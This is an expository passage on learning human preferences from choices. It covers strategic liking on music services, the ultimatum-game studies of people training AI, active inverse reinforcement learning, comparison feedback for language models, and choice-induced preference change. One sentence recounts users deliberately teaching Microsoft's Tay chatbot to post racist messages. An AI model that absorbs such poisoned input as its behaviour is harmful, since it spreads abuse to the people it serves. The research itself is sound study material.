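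The counts also don't show whether the likes were sincere. A person who clicks "like" on twice as many songs may like all of them, in which case a literal learner would interpret the clicks correctly. The evidence of insincere likes comes from the survey at the end. One participant hated a song by Blink-182 but clicked "like" because they loved the band and punk music in general. With only two buttons, this was the best available way to signal that they liked the genre. Others ignored songs they enjoyed to avoid hearing too many similar ones, kept several accounts, or used private browsing for anything embarrassing. One deliberately made their YouTube behaviour unpredictable to prevent the algorithm from inferring what they wanted.

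About 47 per cent of answers described strategic behaviour on the participant's own accounts, 28 per cent described none, and the rest were unclear. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the figures are rough because the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it. However, participants who said they had not changed their behaviour during the experiment also responded to the information about likes and listening time, so some people may adapt without noticing.

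This makes engagement harder for a company to interpret. If a new algorithm gets more likes than the old one, users may prefer its recommendations, or they may be working harder to correct them.

### Paying to train an AI

Clicking takes a listener almost no effort, but Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, asked whether people would give up money to influence an AI. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 per cent of the total.

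In five studies, Treiman and colleagues told some participants that their responses would train an AI that makes offers. These participants rejected more unfair offers than people who had not been told about any training, whether or not they could benefit from it themselves. The researchers later invited people to take part again and told them that the AI would not learn from this round. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers.

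An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), describes two experiments of this kind in more detail. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, 110 people believed they were training an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 knew of no training. The first group rejected more offers of $3 or less. The test statistics imply a modest difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike.

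The second experiment added people who believed that only others would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than people who knew of no training, by about 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations. They also rejected more offers of $4, so training seems to have changed which offers people were willing to call fair enough.

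Participants lost little money by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5 per cent of their winnings from one round chosen at random from 24, so rejecting $3 would cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake.

The researchers showed people in the training groups a picture of a webcam in every round to remind them that an AI was learning from them, but did not show it to the others. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from feeling watched, which could make people more principled even if they gave no thought to what the AI would learn.

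### Distorted data or a different preference

Treiman and colleagues treat the change in behaviour as a problem for developers, because an AI trained on these responses would misjudge what people do when they aren't training one. But the responses may be good evidence of which offers people want an AI to make, which can differ from the offers they would accept themselves. Similarly, parents who swear when they are alone but not in front of a child are still showing how they want the child to speak. If so, an AI that has to predict which offers people will accept should learn from ordinary play, while one that has to decide what to offer might do better to learn from the training rounds.

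The people who trained an AI for others give this reading some support, since they had no later offers of their own to improve. But people kept rejecting low offers after the AI stopped learning, which counts against the idea that they did so only to make the AI fair. Treiman and colleagues think the new behaviour had become a habit. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool suggests that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they may not have been thinking about future consequences.

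*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) later examined whether people deliberate about what they teach an AI. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers, including offers they might make themselves in a later session. This reverses the financial incentive. If the AI learns to accept $2, the participant who trained it can keep $8, so someone trying to earn the most money should accept low offers during training. Across three experiments, people instead rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is good evidence against a calculated pursuit of money but weaker evidence against deliberation, because a person could decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair deals.

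Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, found less generosity towards strangers in the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to share the money. They told participants that their choices would train an algorithm that affected later players. People shared more equally only if the algorithm might also harm the participants themselves. The difference between the games could explain the disagreement, since rejecting an unfair offer punishes somebody who was stingy, while sharing in the dictator game rewards somebody who has done nothing.

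In another experiment, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's choices influenced the algorithm. People chose more selfishly when their choices had less influence, and algorithms trained on those choices favoured selfish decisions. Users of a chatbot that learns from millions of people might therefore show little of the extra fairness that Treiman and colleagues observed. This argument doesn't apply to a personal feed, which depends mostly on one user's clicks.

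People also don't always teach a machine the behavior they would want from it. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, though presumably few of them wanted a racist assistant, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

One way to avoid guessing is to ask about the AI's behaviour separately. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asks participants to rate how socially appropriate each possible choice in an economic game would be, with either a person or a language model as the decision-maker. Such ratings concern what a decision-maker ought to do, so researchers don't have to separate them from what the rater hopes to earn.

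### What a learner can do about it

A learner's model of how a person chooses can include the person's beliefs about the learner. The value Q* of each response then depends on the recommendations the person expects to receive afterwards. In the cat video example, this reduced the odds from 7.4 to 1.7. But this requires knowing what people believe about the algorithm, how far ahead they look and how many of them are strategic. The learner can't infer all of this from the same clicks it uses to infer their tastes, so it would have to ask users, or set their beliefs experimentally as Cen and colleagues did.

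It is not safe to assume that people who act strategically are perfectly informed. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) show that people who misjudge how much weight an algorithm gives to each feature will put too much effort into changing some features and too little into others. Their user studies support the idea that people make such errors. The errors can leave the firm using the algorithm better or worse off than if people made none. Even a correct model of how people behave may become wrong when the algorithm changes, because people will respond to the new algorithm too. For example, if a video service starts giving skips less weight, someone who wants to avoid cat videos will look for a stronger signal.

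Another approach is for the service to give randomly assigned groups of users different information about its algorithm while showing every group the same recommendations. The size of the difference in their responses shows how much users' behaviour depends on what they believe about the algorithm. This comparison only yields averages, so it can't show which individuals are strategic. The information should be true, since users who catch a service misleading them have reason to ignore what it tells them later.

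People also have to read what the service tells them. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants in the ultimatum game choose whether an AI could train on their responses and whether to read how it would use them. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, detailed explanations had about the same effect as brief ones. Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure changes behaviour only if people engage with it, but those who chose to read may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Either way, the data mixes responses from both groups, and a developer can't separate them without logging who read the explanation.

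Staying silent about such training would not solve the problem. Privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose it, and users who are told nothing make up their own theories, as the third group in the music experiment seems to have done. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* also notes that complete secrecy can harm even the institution that practises it.

A learner can also compare the choices people make when those choices have later consequences with the ones they make when there are none. Suppose people accept a $2 offer 60 per cent of the time in ordinary play and 40 per cent of the time when they are training an AI. Under the noisy-choice model, the odds of accepting fall from 1.5 to 0.67, so training has added about 0.8 to the value of rejecting, in units of β times value. The learner can then use the ordinary rounds to infer what people will take for themselves,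 and the 0.8 to measure how much they care about influencing the AI.

This subtraction works only if the two groups are alike and differ only in whether their choices have consequences, and the webcam in the ultimatum experiments makes that doubtful. People in the group without consequences must also believe that their choices have none, and behave accordingly. Private browsing is an imperfect source of such data because people choose what to do there, and some of Cen and colleagues' participants reserved it for things they would rather hide. Habits are also a problem, because people who had trained an AI did not return to their old behaviour when the training stopped. A researcher therefore needs to record ordinary play before the training begins or use different people. Regular users of music services may have no untrained behaviour left to record.

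Some strategic behaviour would be unnecessary if users could tell the service more about what they want. The person who hated one Blink-182 song needed a way to reject the song and still ask for more of the genre, and the cat video viewer needed a way to enjoy one video without being recommended more. A service could offer separate buttons for "I enjoyed this" and "show me more like this". Users would still have to believe that the service treats the two differently, and would probably test this by watching a cat video and checking what it recommended next.

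## Choices the learner asks for

A learner can experiment on a user by choosing the situation and leaving the person free to choose within it. For example, a host who wonders which fruit a guest likes could offer an apple and a pear, rather than wait to see what the guest takes from the fruit bowl. Users can also experiment on the learner, as when someone watches one cat video to see what the service recommends next.

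Asking is especially useful for situations that rarely arise on their own. For example, ordinary driving records contain few near-collisions, although a self-driving car most needs to behave well in them. But people have limited time and patience, so the learner has to work out which questions are worth asking.

### How much an answer is worth

The usual measure is expected information gain, which is how much the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function. Jeon and colleagues write it as

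gain = E[log₂(P(c | r, C) / P(c | C))],

where P(c | C) is the probability the learner currently gives to the person picking c, averaged over all the reward functions it considers possible. E averages over those reward functions and over the answers the person might give. The gain equals the unpredictability of the answer now, minus the unpredictability that would remain if the learner already knew what the person wanted. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is what one learns from the result of a fair coin toss.

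Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the person prefers apples to pears or pears to apples.

| Options offered | Learner's belief that the person prefers apples | How often the person picks the fruit they prefer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh apple, mouldy apple | 50% | Always | 0 bits |
| Apple, pear | 50% | Always | 1 bit |
| Apple, pear | 50% | 88% | 0.47 bits |
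| Apple, pear | 50% | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| Apple, pear | 95% | Always | 0.29 bits |

The learner gains no information from the first question because everyone takes the fresh apple. The second is as informative as a two-option question can be, and three questions like it could single out one of eight reward functions. (In the third and fourth rows, β times the margin is 2 and 0.5, as in the earlier examples.) The learner gains little on average from the last question because the answer will probably confirm what it already believes.

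An unpredictable answer can still be uninformative. If the host holds out two identical apples, nobody can predict which one the guest will take, even knowing everything about the guest's tastes, so the choice gives the host 0 bits of information about those tastes.

### Asking for demonstrations

In active IRL, the learner picks a starting state and the person shows what they would do from there. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier rules for picking the state. Lopes and colleagues, who introduced active IRL in 2009, had the learner ask about the state in which it was least certain of the person's action probabilities. This can waste questions on a state where the learner already knows the best action but not exactly how often the person takes it. A rule from 2018 picks the starting state from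 which the learner's current plan risks losing the most reward. But the mistake that loses the reward may come much later on the path, and a question about that later point would be more useful.

Under a third rule, from 2023, the learner asks for a whole path, starting where the person's actions along the way are hardest to predict. This has the same weakness as offering two identical apples. Bajgar and colleagues test the rule on a small grid containing a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so a noisy chooser picks among them at random, and the learner can keep asking for demonstrations from that uninformative square forever.

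Bajgar and colleagues propose two rules, both based on information gain, for choosing which demonstrations to request. Under the first, the learner requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about the reward function. Under the second, it requests demonstrations expected to reveal whether some other action would be better than its planned one by more than a set amount. The two rules can lead to different requests. A robot that fetches fruit may only need to know that the guest likes apples best, while a researcher studying the guest's tastes would also want to know how pears compare with plums.

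For the second rule, they prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations the learner needs before its plan is probably close to optimal. They describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with people who make mistakes. Earlier guarantees assumed perfect demonstrators, whom the learner needs to observe only once in each state. The new guarantee still assumes that people follow the noisy-choice formula and that the learner knows β and everything about the environment except the rewards.

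### Changing the environment

Better questions about a single environment can't remove the ambiguity that reward shaping causes. In the house and garden example, the original and shaped reward functions predict the same behaviour in both places, so every question about either place yields 0 bits of information.

The learner can fix this by locking the garden gate and telling the person, who would otherwise set out under either reward function. With β at 1, someone in the house who knows the gate is locked will set out half the time under the original reward function, and 99.99 per cent of the time under the shaped one, which still rewards every attempt. The expected information gain from watching one choice is now about 0.31 bits. If the person stays in the house, the odds move by about 4,000 to 1 in favour of the original reward function. If they try the gate, the odds move by 2 to 1 in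 favour of the shaped one, and the learner should watch a few more times.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a similar example with a maze. A mouse always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it when that doesn't make the route longer. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, the mouse goes to y, which is 4 steps away, instead of x, which is 11 steps away. If it stays wherever it ends up and the discount factor γ is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) as much as x.

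Amin and Singh first suppose that the learner can build any environment from a fixed set of states. The learner starts with a knockout tournament, offering the person direct choices between pairs of states until it finds the best and the worst. It then compares every other state with a lottery between those two. If apples are the best fruit and plums the worst, the learner offers a choice between a certain pear and an even chance of an apple or a plum. Someone who takes the pear values it at more than halfway between a plum and an apple, so the next lottery gives a 75 per cent chance of an apple. Each answer halves the range of possible values, and after seven answers the learner knows the value of a pear to within 1 per cent of the distance between plums and apples.

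The learner can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. Only the units and zero point of the reward remain undetermined, and these do not affect behaviour. But the result assumes that the person acts optimally and is not indifferent to everything, and that the learner sees what they would do in every state.

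Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into a part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy on the road, and a part that belongs to the task, such as parking the car. A learner that can set the second part can use it to measure the first. Suppose that in each state the person may stay or leave for a reference state worth 0. If they stay even when the learner subtracts 0.5 from the reward for staying, the state is worth at least 0.5 to them. When values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are, because each demonstration reveals the person's choice in every state. With 1,000 states, the learner would still need to know 7,000 choices.

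Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't choose its tasks. It proposes a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the plan falls short by more than ε. Their method keeps a set of possible reward functions and plans for the one at its centre, so each mistake rules out part of the set. It makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is now the number of values the learner has to find. They prove that any method must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Unlike the learner that sets its own tasks, this one may never learn what the person wants. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, even though many reward functions remain possible.

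### Choosing from a list of environments

A robotics laboratory can't build every conceivable environment, but it can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a table. For a learner with a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh suggest always picking the one expected to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this strategy does nearly as well as the best possible one if the learner may run somewhat more experiments. They also show how little a single environment can reveal. On 10 by 10 mazes in which the best square was worth 10, the largest error in a square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the most accurate single-maze method they tried.

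*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest recent result. Its learner first cycles through all the environments on a list until it has a reliable rough estimate of the reward function. It then picks environments in which good behaviour depends on aspects of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from acting on the inferred reward function shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, even in the least favourable environment on the list, and this rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward function that carried over equally well. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already found that designed environments work better than random ones, but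 it gave no guarantees.

The 1/n rate applies only after the first phase, and the bound on that phase can grow with the length of the list. Villin and colleagues found that a much shorter first phase worked well in practice. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows β. If the person chooses less well than the learner assumes, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the shortfall, and more demonstrations won't remove it.

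All these methods require the person to want the same things in every environment. This is plausible when a researcher changes the weight of a cup in a laboratory. It is less plausible when a researcher puts someone in an artificial maze to find out what they care about at home, where they may have other concerns.

Expected gain is also only an average, so a question with a high expected gain may still have a likely answer that reveals almost nothing. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) therefore suggests picking the source of data with the largest gain in the worst case. For example, if eight reward functions are possible and the answers are reliable, a question that splits them into two groups of four always leaves four. A question that separates one function from the other seven might identify the right one immediately, but will probably leave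 seven.

### The smallest set of demonstrations

A learner has to choose its questions without knowing the answers, whereas a teacher who knows the reward function can pick the most useful demonstrations. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) describe a program that looks for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner could work out the best behaviour in every state.

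A perfect demonstrator's action rules out every reward function under which another action would have been better. The program lists everything the complete optimal policy would rule out this way and removes duplicates. It then repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most remaining items, until none are left. In a grid of six white and grey squares, a walk from one starting point shows only that grey is no better than white, but a walk from the top right corner rules out as many reward functions as the whole policy does. On 9 by 9 grids with eight features, the program chose about 17 single actions on average. A learner that saw only those actions chose a wrong action in fewer than 1 per cent of states.

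The size of the smallest such set is also the minimum number of demonstrations an active learner needs, if it takes demonstrations literally. The answers to its questions are themselves a set of demonstrations, which a teacher could have chosen. Brown and Niekum's program finds the smallest set only approximately, so its result is more a benchmark than a strict bound. A learner that knows it is being taught, like the pragmatic robot on the lawn, can infer more from each demonstration. Brown and Niekum built such a learner, and it needed fewer demonstrations in a simulated ball-sorting task.

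They used the benchmark to compare several kinds of active learner on 100 random grids. All did about equally well at first. With more questions, learners that asked where the person's action was hardest to predict did no better than those that asked at random, which supports Bajgar and colleagues' criticism of choosing questions this way. Learners that asked where the current plan risked the largest loss came close to the teacher's performance.

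Real teachers adapt their examples to the learner. A driving instructor who notices that a pupil can't reverse into a parking space will demonstrate that next. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) studies a program that observes the learner's current policy and picks the demonstration that will bring the learner's estimate closest to the truth. The number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required, as long as the teacher knows exactly how the learner updates its estimate and has a rich enough choice of demonstrations. In a simulated driving task, a teacher with only a rough idea of the learner's policy did almost as well.

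### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends Brown and Niekum's approach to several environments and to four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward function the most when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited.

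The order changes because a demonstration shows that one path is better than all the others from the same starting point, but not how those others rank against each other. If a guest crosses the room for an apple, that one demonstration can show that the guest prefers it to everything nearby. But if an apple is always within reach, no number of demonstrations will show whether the guest prefers pears to plums. A comparison shows only which of two paths the person prefers, but it can be between any two paths.

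Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward function ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Their program therefore selects the environments first, then the feedback within them. They tested it on 50 small ordinary grids and 50 grids with lava, holding out a fifth of each for the final test. Learners taught by the program lost no reward on the held-out ordinary grids and almost none on those with lava. Learners given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse on both. On the lava grids, random emergency stops were more useful than random comparisons, because people stop a robot just before it reaches the lava, while two random paths seldom differ in how much lava they touch. The teacher in these tests knew the true reward function and the feedback contained no errors, so the results show what good questions could achieve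 but don't show how a learner would find them.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern with a learner that did not know the reward function. In each of ten rounds on grids of coloured squares, it could ask for a demonstration or a comparison, and it chose whichever it expected to leave fewer possible reward functions. Demonstrations were more useful early on, and comparisons later helped settle the details. Using both was more accurate than demonstrations alone and faster than comparisons alone. The simulated people made no mistakes, and the learner judged demonstrations by their average result but comparisons by their worst, which may have favoured demonstrations. The learner also ignored the person's effort. Driving a route takes much longer than saying which of two recordings is better, so a learner that counted minutes instead of questions might switch to comparisons earlier.

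### Two answers and no third

Developers who train language models mostly ask for comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) call this an established way to collect human feedback on a large scale, and note that researchers use it because they assume people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. In their simulations with six kinds of feedback, descriptions of which kinds of situation are good or bad generally did best, but no kind was best in every case.

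A rater can pick either of two answers, but someone else chose which two to compare. If both answers are bad, the rater can't show this by picking one or by calling a tie.

A "neither" button would help. Suppose the two answers are worth r₁ and r₂ to the rater, and rejecting both is worth 0, all in units of β times value. Under the noisy-choice model,

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The rater rejects both answers 91 per cent of the time if each is worth −3, and 2 per cent of the time if each is worth 3. Without the "neither" button, the rater picks each answer half the time in either case. The developer would still have to tell raters what happens when they choose "neither". Raters who expect the chatbot to try again may reject two decent answers in the hope of a better one, while those who expect it to refuse to answer may accept a poor one.

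Information gain also matters when a developer chooses which pairs of answers to send to raters. The developer should look for pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree. Choosing the pairs whose outcome the reward model is least sure of could yield many pairs of nearly identical answers, and comparing those reveals little about the raters' preferences. Looking for disagreement would not remove the confounding that arises when users write the prompts themselves, but a developer who chooses the pairs can also choose the prompts.

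### When people choose how to answer

So far the learner has decided what kind of feedback to ask for, but someone standing next to a robot can often decide whether to push its arm, tell it something or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice, and point out that it is also evidence of what the person wants. If someone presses the off switch when they could have corrected the robot's path, they probably thought no correction would be good enough.

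In their model, the person first chooses a type of feedback and then a particular action of that type. The probability of choosing type i is

P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ · vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the average reward the person can expect from using type i, and the sum runs over all the types available. The number β₀ measures how reliably the person picks the best type. It may differ from the β for the second step, because someone may know perfectly well that the arm needs a push and still push it clumsily.

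Suppose a robot is heading for a goal worth 2, and every path it could take crosses lava. The learner thinks it equally likely that crossing the lava is worth −5 or 0 to the person. Switching the robot off is worth 0, and β and β₀ are both 1. The person switches it off. A learner that compares only switching off with carrying on gets odds of 8 to 1 that the lava is bad. One that also considers the corrections the person could have made gets about 17 to 1, because a person who wanted to intervene would have had little reason to give up the goal if the lava were harmless.

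Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two layouts. In one, every correction led through lava, so the best choice was to switch the robot off. In the other, a correction could guide the robot safely to the goal. A robot that took the meta-choice into account learned more in both. It became more certain that lava was bad in the first layout, and in the second it inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal was important. It also lost less reward in new environments than a robot that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew with β₀. When β₀ was 0, meaning people picked the type of feedback at random, the two robots did equally well, because the robot that modeled the meta-choice used the correct value of β₀.

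A real robot would have to guess β₀. In a further simulation, wrong guesses did little harm if people gave at least moderate thought to which type of feedback they used. But when people hadn't thought about it and the robot assumed they had, it drew badly wrong conclusions and lost much more reward. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise against making that assumption about people who choose their type of feedback poorly. The simulated people also found every type equally easy to use. If the robot's arm is heavy or out of reach, a real person may press the switch because it is closer, and the robot would conclude that they hated every path it could have taken.

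## Whether choosing reveals a preference or changes it

All the methods so far treat a preference as something that exists before the choice and stays the same after it. According to *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), research that uses choice data depends on this stability but rarely discusses it. If the assumption is wrong, and taking an apple makes people like apples more, a learner that offers someone an apple and a pear may help to create the preference it records. (This differs from the case of people who are still learning their task, such as those Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, who gradually discover rewards that stay the same.)

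### The free-choice experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment in 1956. People rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. Dozens of studies found that the chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one tends to fall. Psychologists add the rise and the fall together and call the total the spread. If someone rates an apple and a pear 6 out of 10 each, chooses the apple, and then rates the apple 7 and the pear 5, the spread is 2.

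The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who chose the apple over the pear is bothered by the pear's good qualities, and gets rid of the discomfort by liking the apple more and the pear less.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, object that the spread between the ratings of chosen and rejected items would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two items the same rating usually already likes one of them better. The choice provides new evidence of which one. The same preference influences the person's later ratings, so the chosen item will usually be rated higher.

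Suppose 100 people each give an apple and a pear a 6. Half of them really value the apple at 7 and the pear at 5, and the other half the reverse, but every rating happened to be one point out. Their values never change. They choose according to the noisy-choice model with β at 1, so 88 take the fruit they value more and 12 take the other. They then rate both fruits again, with fresh errors that average out to zero. The 88 put the chosen fruit 2 points ahead on average, and the 12 put it 2 points behind. The mean spread is

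(88 × 2 − 12 × 2) / 100 = 1.52.

An experimenter who expected a spread of zero would conclude that choosing had changed people's preferences by a point and a half.

Comparing people who chose with people who didn't, as Brehm did, doesn't solve the problem. About a quarter of people in such experiments choose the item they initially rated lower, and researchers who used this comparison left them out. They couldn't leave out the corresponding people in the group that didn't choose, because nobody knew what those people would have chosen. Only that group therefore still contained the people whose ratings were likely to move in favor of the item they initially rated lower.

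The same mistake can occur without any second rating. In a 2007 experiment, Egan, Santos and Bloom offered four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys a series of choices between two stickers or two sweets. Chen and Risen illustrate the problem using fruit. Suppose someone seems to like apples, bananas and cherries equally, takes an apple over a banana, and then chooses between a banana and a cherry. There are six possible orders of preference, and the first choice rules out the three that put bananas above apples. Cherries rank above bananas in two of the remaining three, so we should expect the person to take the banana only a third of the time, even if rejecting it had no effect on their preferences. The children took the item they had rejected 37 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when the experimenter had given them the first item.

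### Rating everything twice before choosing

To fix this, Chen and Risen had some people choose only after ranking everything twice. These people's second ranking couldn't be a reaction to a choice they hadn't made and didn't know was coming. But their later choice still revealed which item they preferred, so this group shows the spread that a fixed preference would produce. In the example with 100 people, that spread would again be 1.52, and any extra spread in the group that chose between rankings would be an effect of choosing.

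In the first of two studies, 80 students ranked 15 art prints and then chose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth. They also made 11 other choices, and knew they would receive a poster of only one of the prints they chose. Since people may feel little need to justify a choice that probably won't count, the 100 students in the second study made only two choices and expected to receive both prints they chose.

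| Study | Mean spread when people chose between the rankings | Mean spread when people chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks |
| Second | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks |

People who had not yet chosen therefore showed about half to four fifths of the usual effect. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first study and was borderline in the second (p = 0.06), so choosing may still have a real effect.

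Chen and Risen also offered a proof that a fixed preference must always produce a positive spread under a few reasonable assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that this is not always true, though it holds when the two first ratings are equal, as in the example above. The spread can be negative. Suppose everyone values the apple half a point more than the pear, and the experimenter selects people whose first ratings happened to put the apple 2 points ahead. When they rate again, the apple's lead averages only half a point. The 62 per cent who take the apple have an average spread of −1.5, because their chosen fruit's lead has shrunk by 1.5 points. The 38 per cent who take the pear have an average spread of +1.5, because their chosen fruit is now 1.5 points less far behind. The average across both groups is about −0.4.

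Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the original design is flawed but argue that decades of consistently positive results are still informative because the flaw need not produce a positive spread. The control groups in both of Chen and Risen's studies had a positive spread, which weakens this argument.

Later researchers adopted this control or others that avoid the flaw. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that unpublished failures explained it. In a two-group study where both sets of results follow bell curves of equal width, this means that a random person who has chosen shows more spread than a random person from the control group about 61 per cent of the time.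 Choosing seems to change preferences, but the effect is modest and varies considerably between people.

Choosing may not change preferences in every kind of decision. A large, preregistered online experiment in *Does Choice Change Preferences?* tested choices under risk that had real consequences for participants, and found no support for an effect of merely choosing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from earlier research that choices change preferences most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

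*Do Decisions Shape Preference?* describes an experiment in which participants rated holiday destinations before and after a "blind" choice that could not reveal their preferences. As Alós-Ferrer and Shi explain, the experimenters had determined the result in advance and led participants to believe that they had chosen it. Their ratings still shifted in favour of the destination they thought they had picked. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study of holiday destinations in which the change was still present three years later, but only if participants had made the choice themselves instead of following a computer's instructions. That comparison alone can't answer Chen and Risen's objection, because only the choices participants made themselves reveal their tastes.

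### Observing oneself

In his 1967 self-perception theory, Daryl Bem proposed that people infer their own attitudes from their free actions, much as an outside observer would. Someone who notices that they have taken an apple every day this week may conclude that they like apples. The theory explains the change in preference without appealing to discomfort.

*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people need to infer their own preferences from their actions because they can't directly observe the processes behind their behaviour. In one experiment it describes, people chose their favourite of several jams, and the experimenters secretly swapped it for another. The participants then explained why they had preferred a jam they had not chosen.

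If people observe themselves as they observe others, they should also consider whether they had a choice when inferring their own views from their actions. Jones and Harris's readers inferred more about a student's opinion of Castro when the student had picked the side. Chen and Risen mention a 1967 experiment in which people wrote essays against their own views. Those who freely agreed to write them came to share the essay's position more than those who had to. Everyone who was asked agreed, so the free group wasn't limited to people who were already sympathetic, and Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply. However, dissonance theory predicts the same result, because arguing against one's views is more uncomfortable when done voluntarily than under orders.

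Dissonance theory suggests that choosing an apple changes how much a person likes it, while Bem's theory suggests that it may change only how much they believe they like it. Suppose someone has no idea whether they prefer apples to pears, and then finds that they have taken an apple. If they apply Bayes' rule with the same numbers as the learner in the first example, they will become 88 per cent confident that they prefer apples. They now know themselves better if a preference led them to the apple, but if they took it only because it was closer, they have probably misjudged themselves and may take more apples as a result. Participants in the blind-choice and jam experiments drew conclusions about their preferences from choices they had not made.

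### Learning from one's own choices and from imposed ones

People also seem to learn differently from the results of a choice when they made it themselves. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), from the École normale supérieure in Paris, describes four experiments by Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues with about a hundred participants. Participants made some choices freely, while the experimenters imposed others, and both kinds could win or lose them money. Participants learned more from good results than from bad ones after a free choice, but equally from both after an imposed one.

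Researchers usually describe this kind of learning with a simple rule. After each result, the person updates the value Q they expect from an option:

new Q = Q + α × (result − Q).

The number α is the learning rate. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Someone who learns equally from good and bad results will value it at 0.5 on average, which is correct. If α is 0.3 for results that are better than expected and 0.1 for worse ones, the value settles around 0.75. Two people could therefore see the same results and end up with different preferences because one chose the option and the other was assigned it. A learner that assumed both people knew the odds would wrongly infer that the person who chose especially liked the option.

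This bias isn't necessarily harmful. In the researchers' simulations, agents with the bias earned the most, and their results varied less. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* also reports higher learning rates after free choices than after instructed ones. This difference might help people concentrate on the actions they intend to use.

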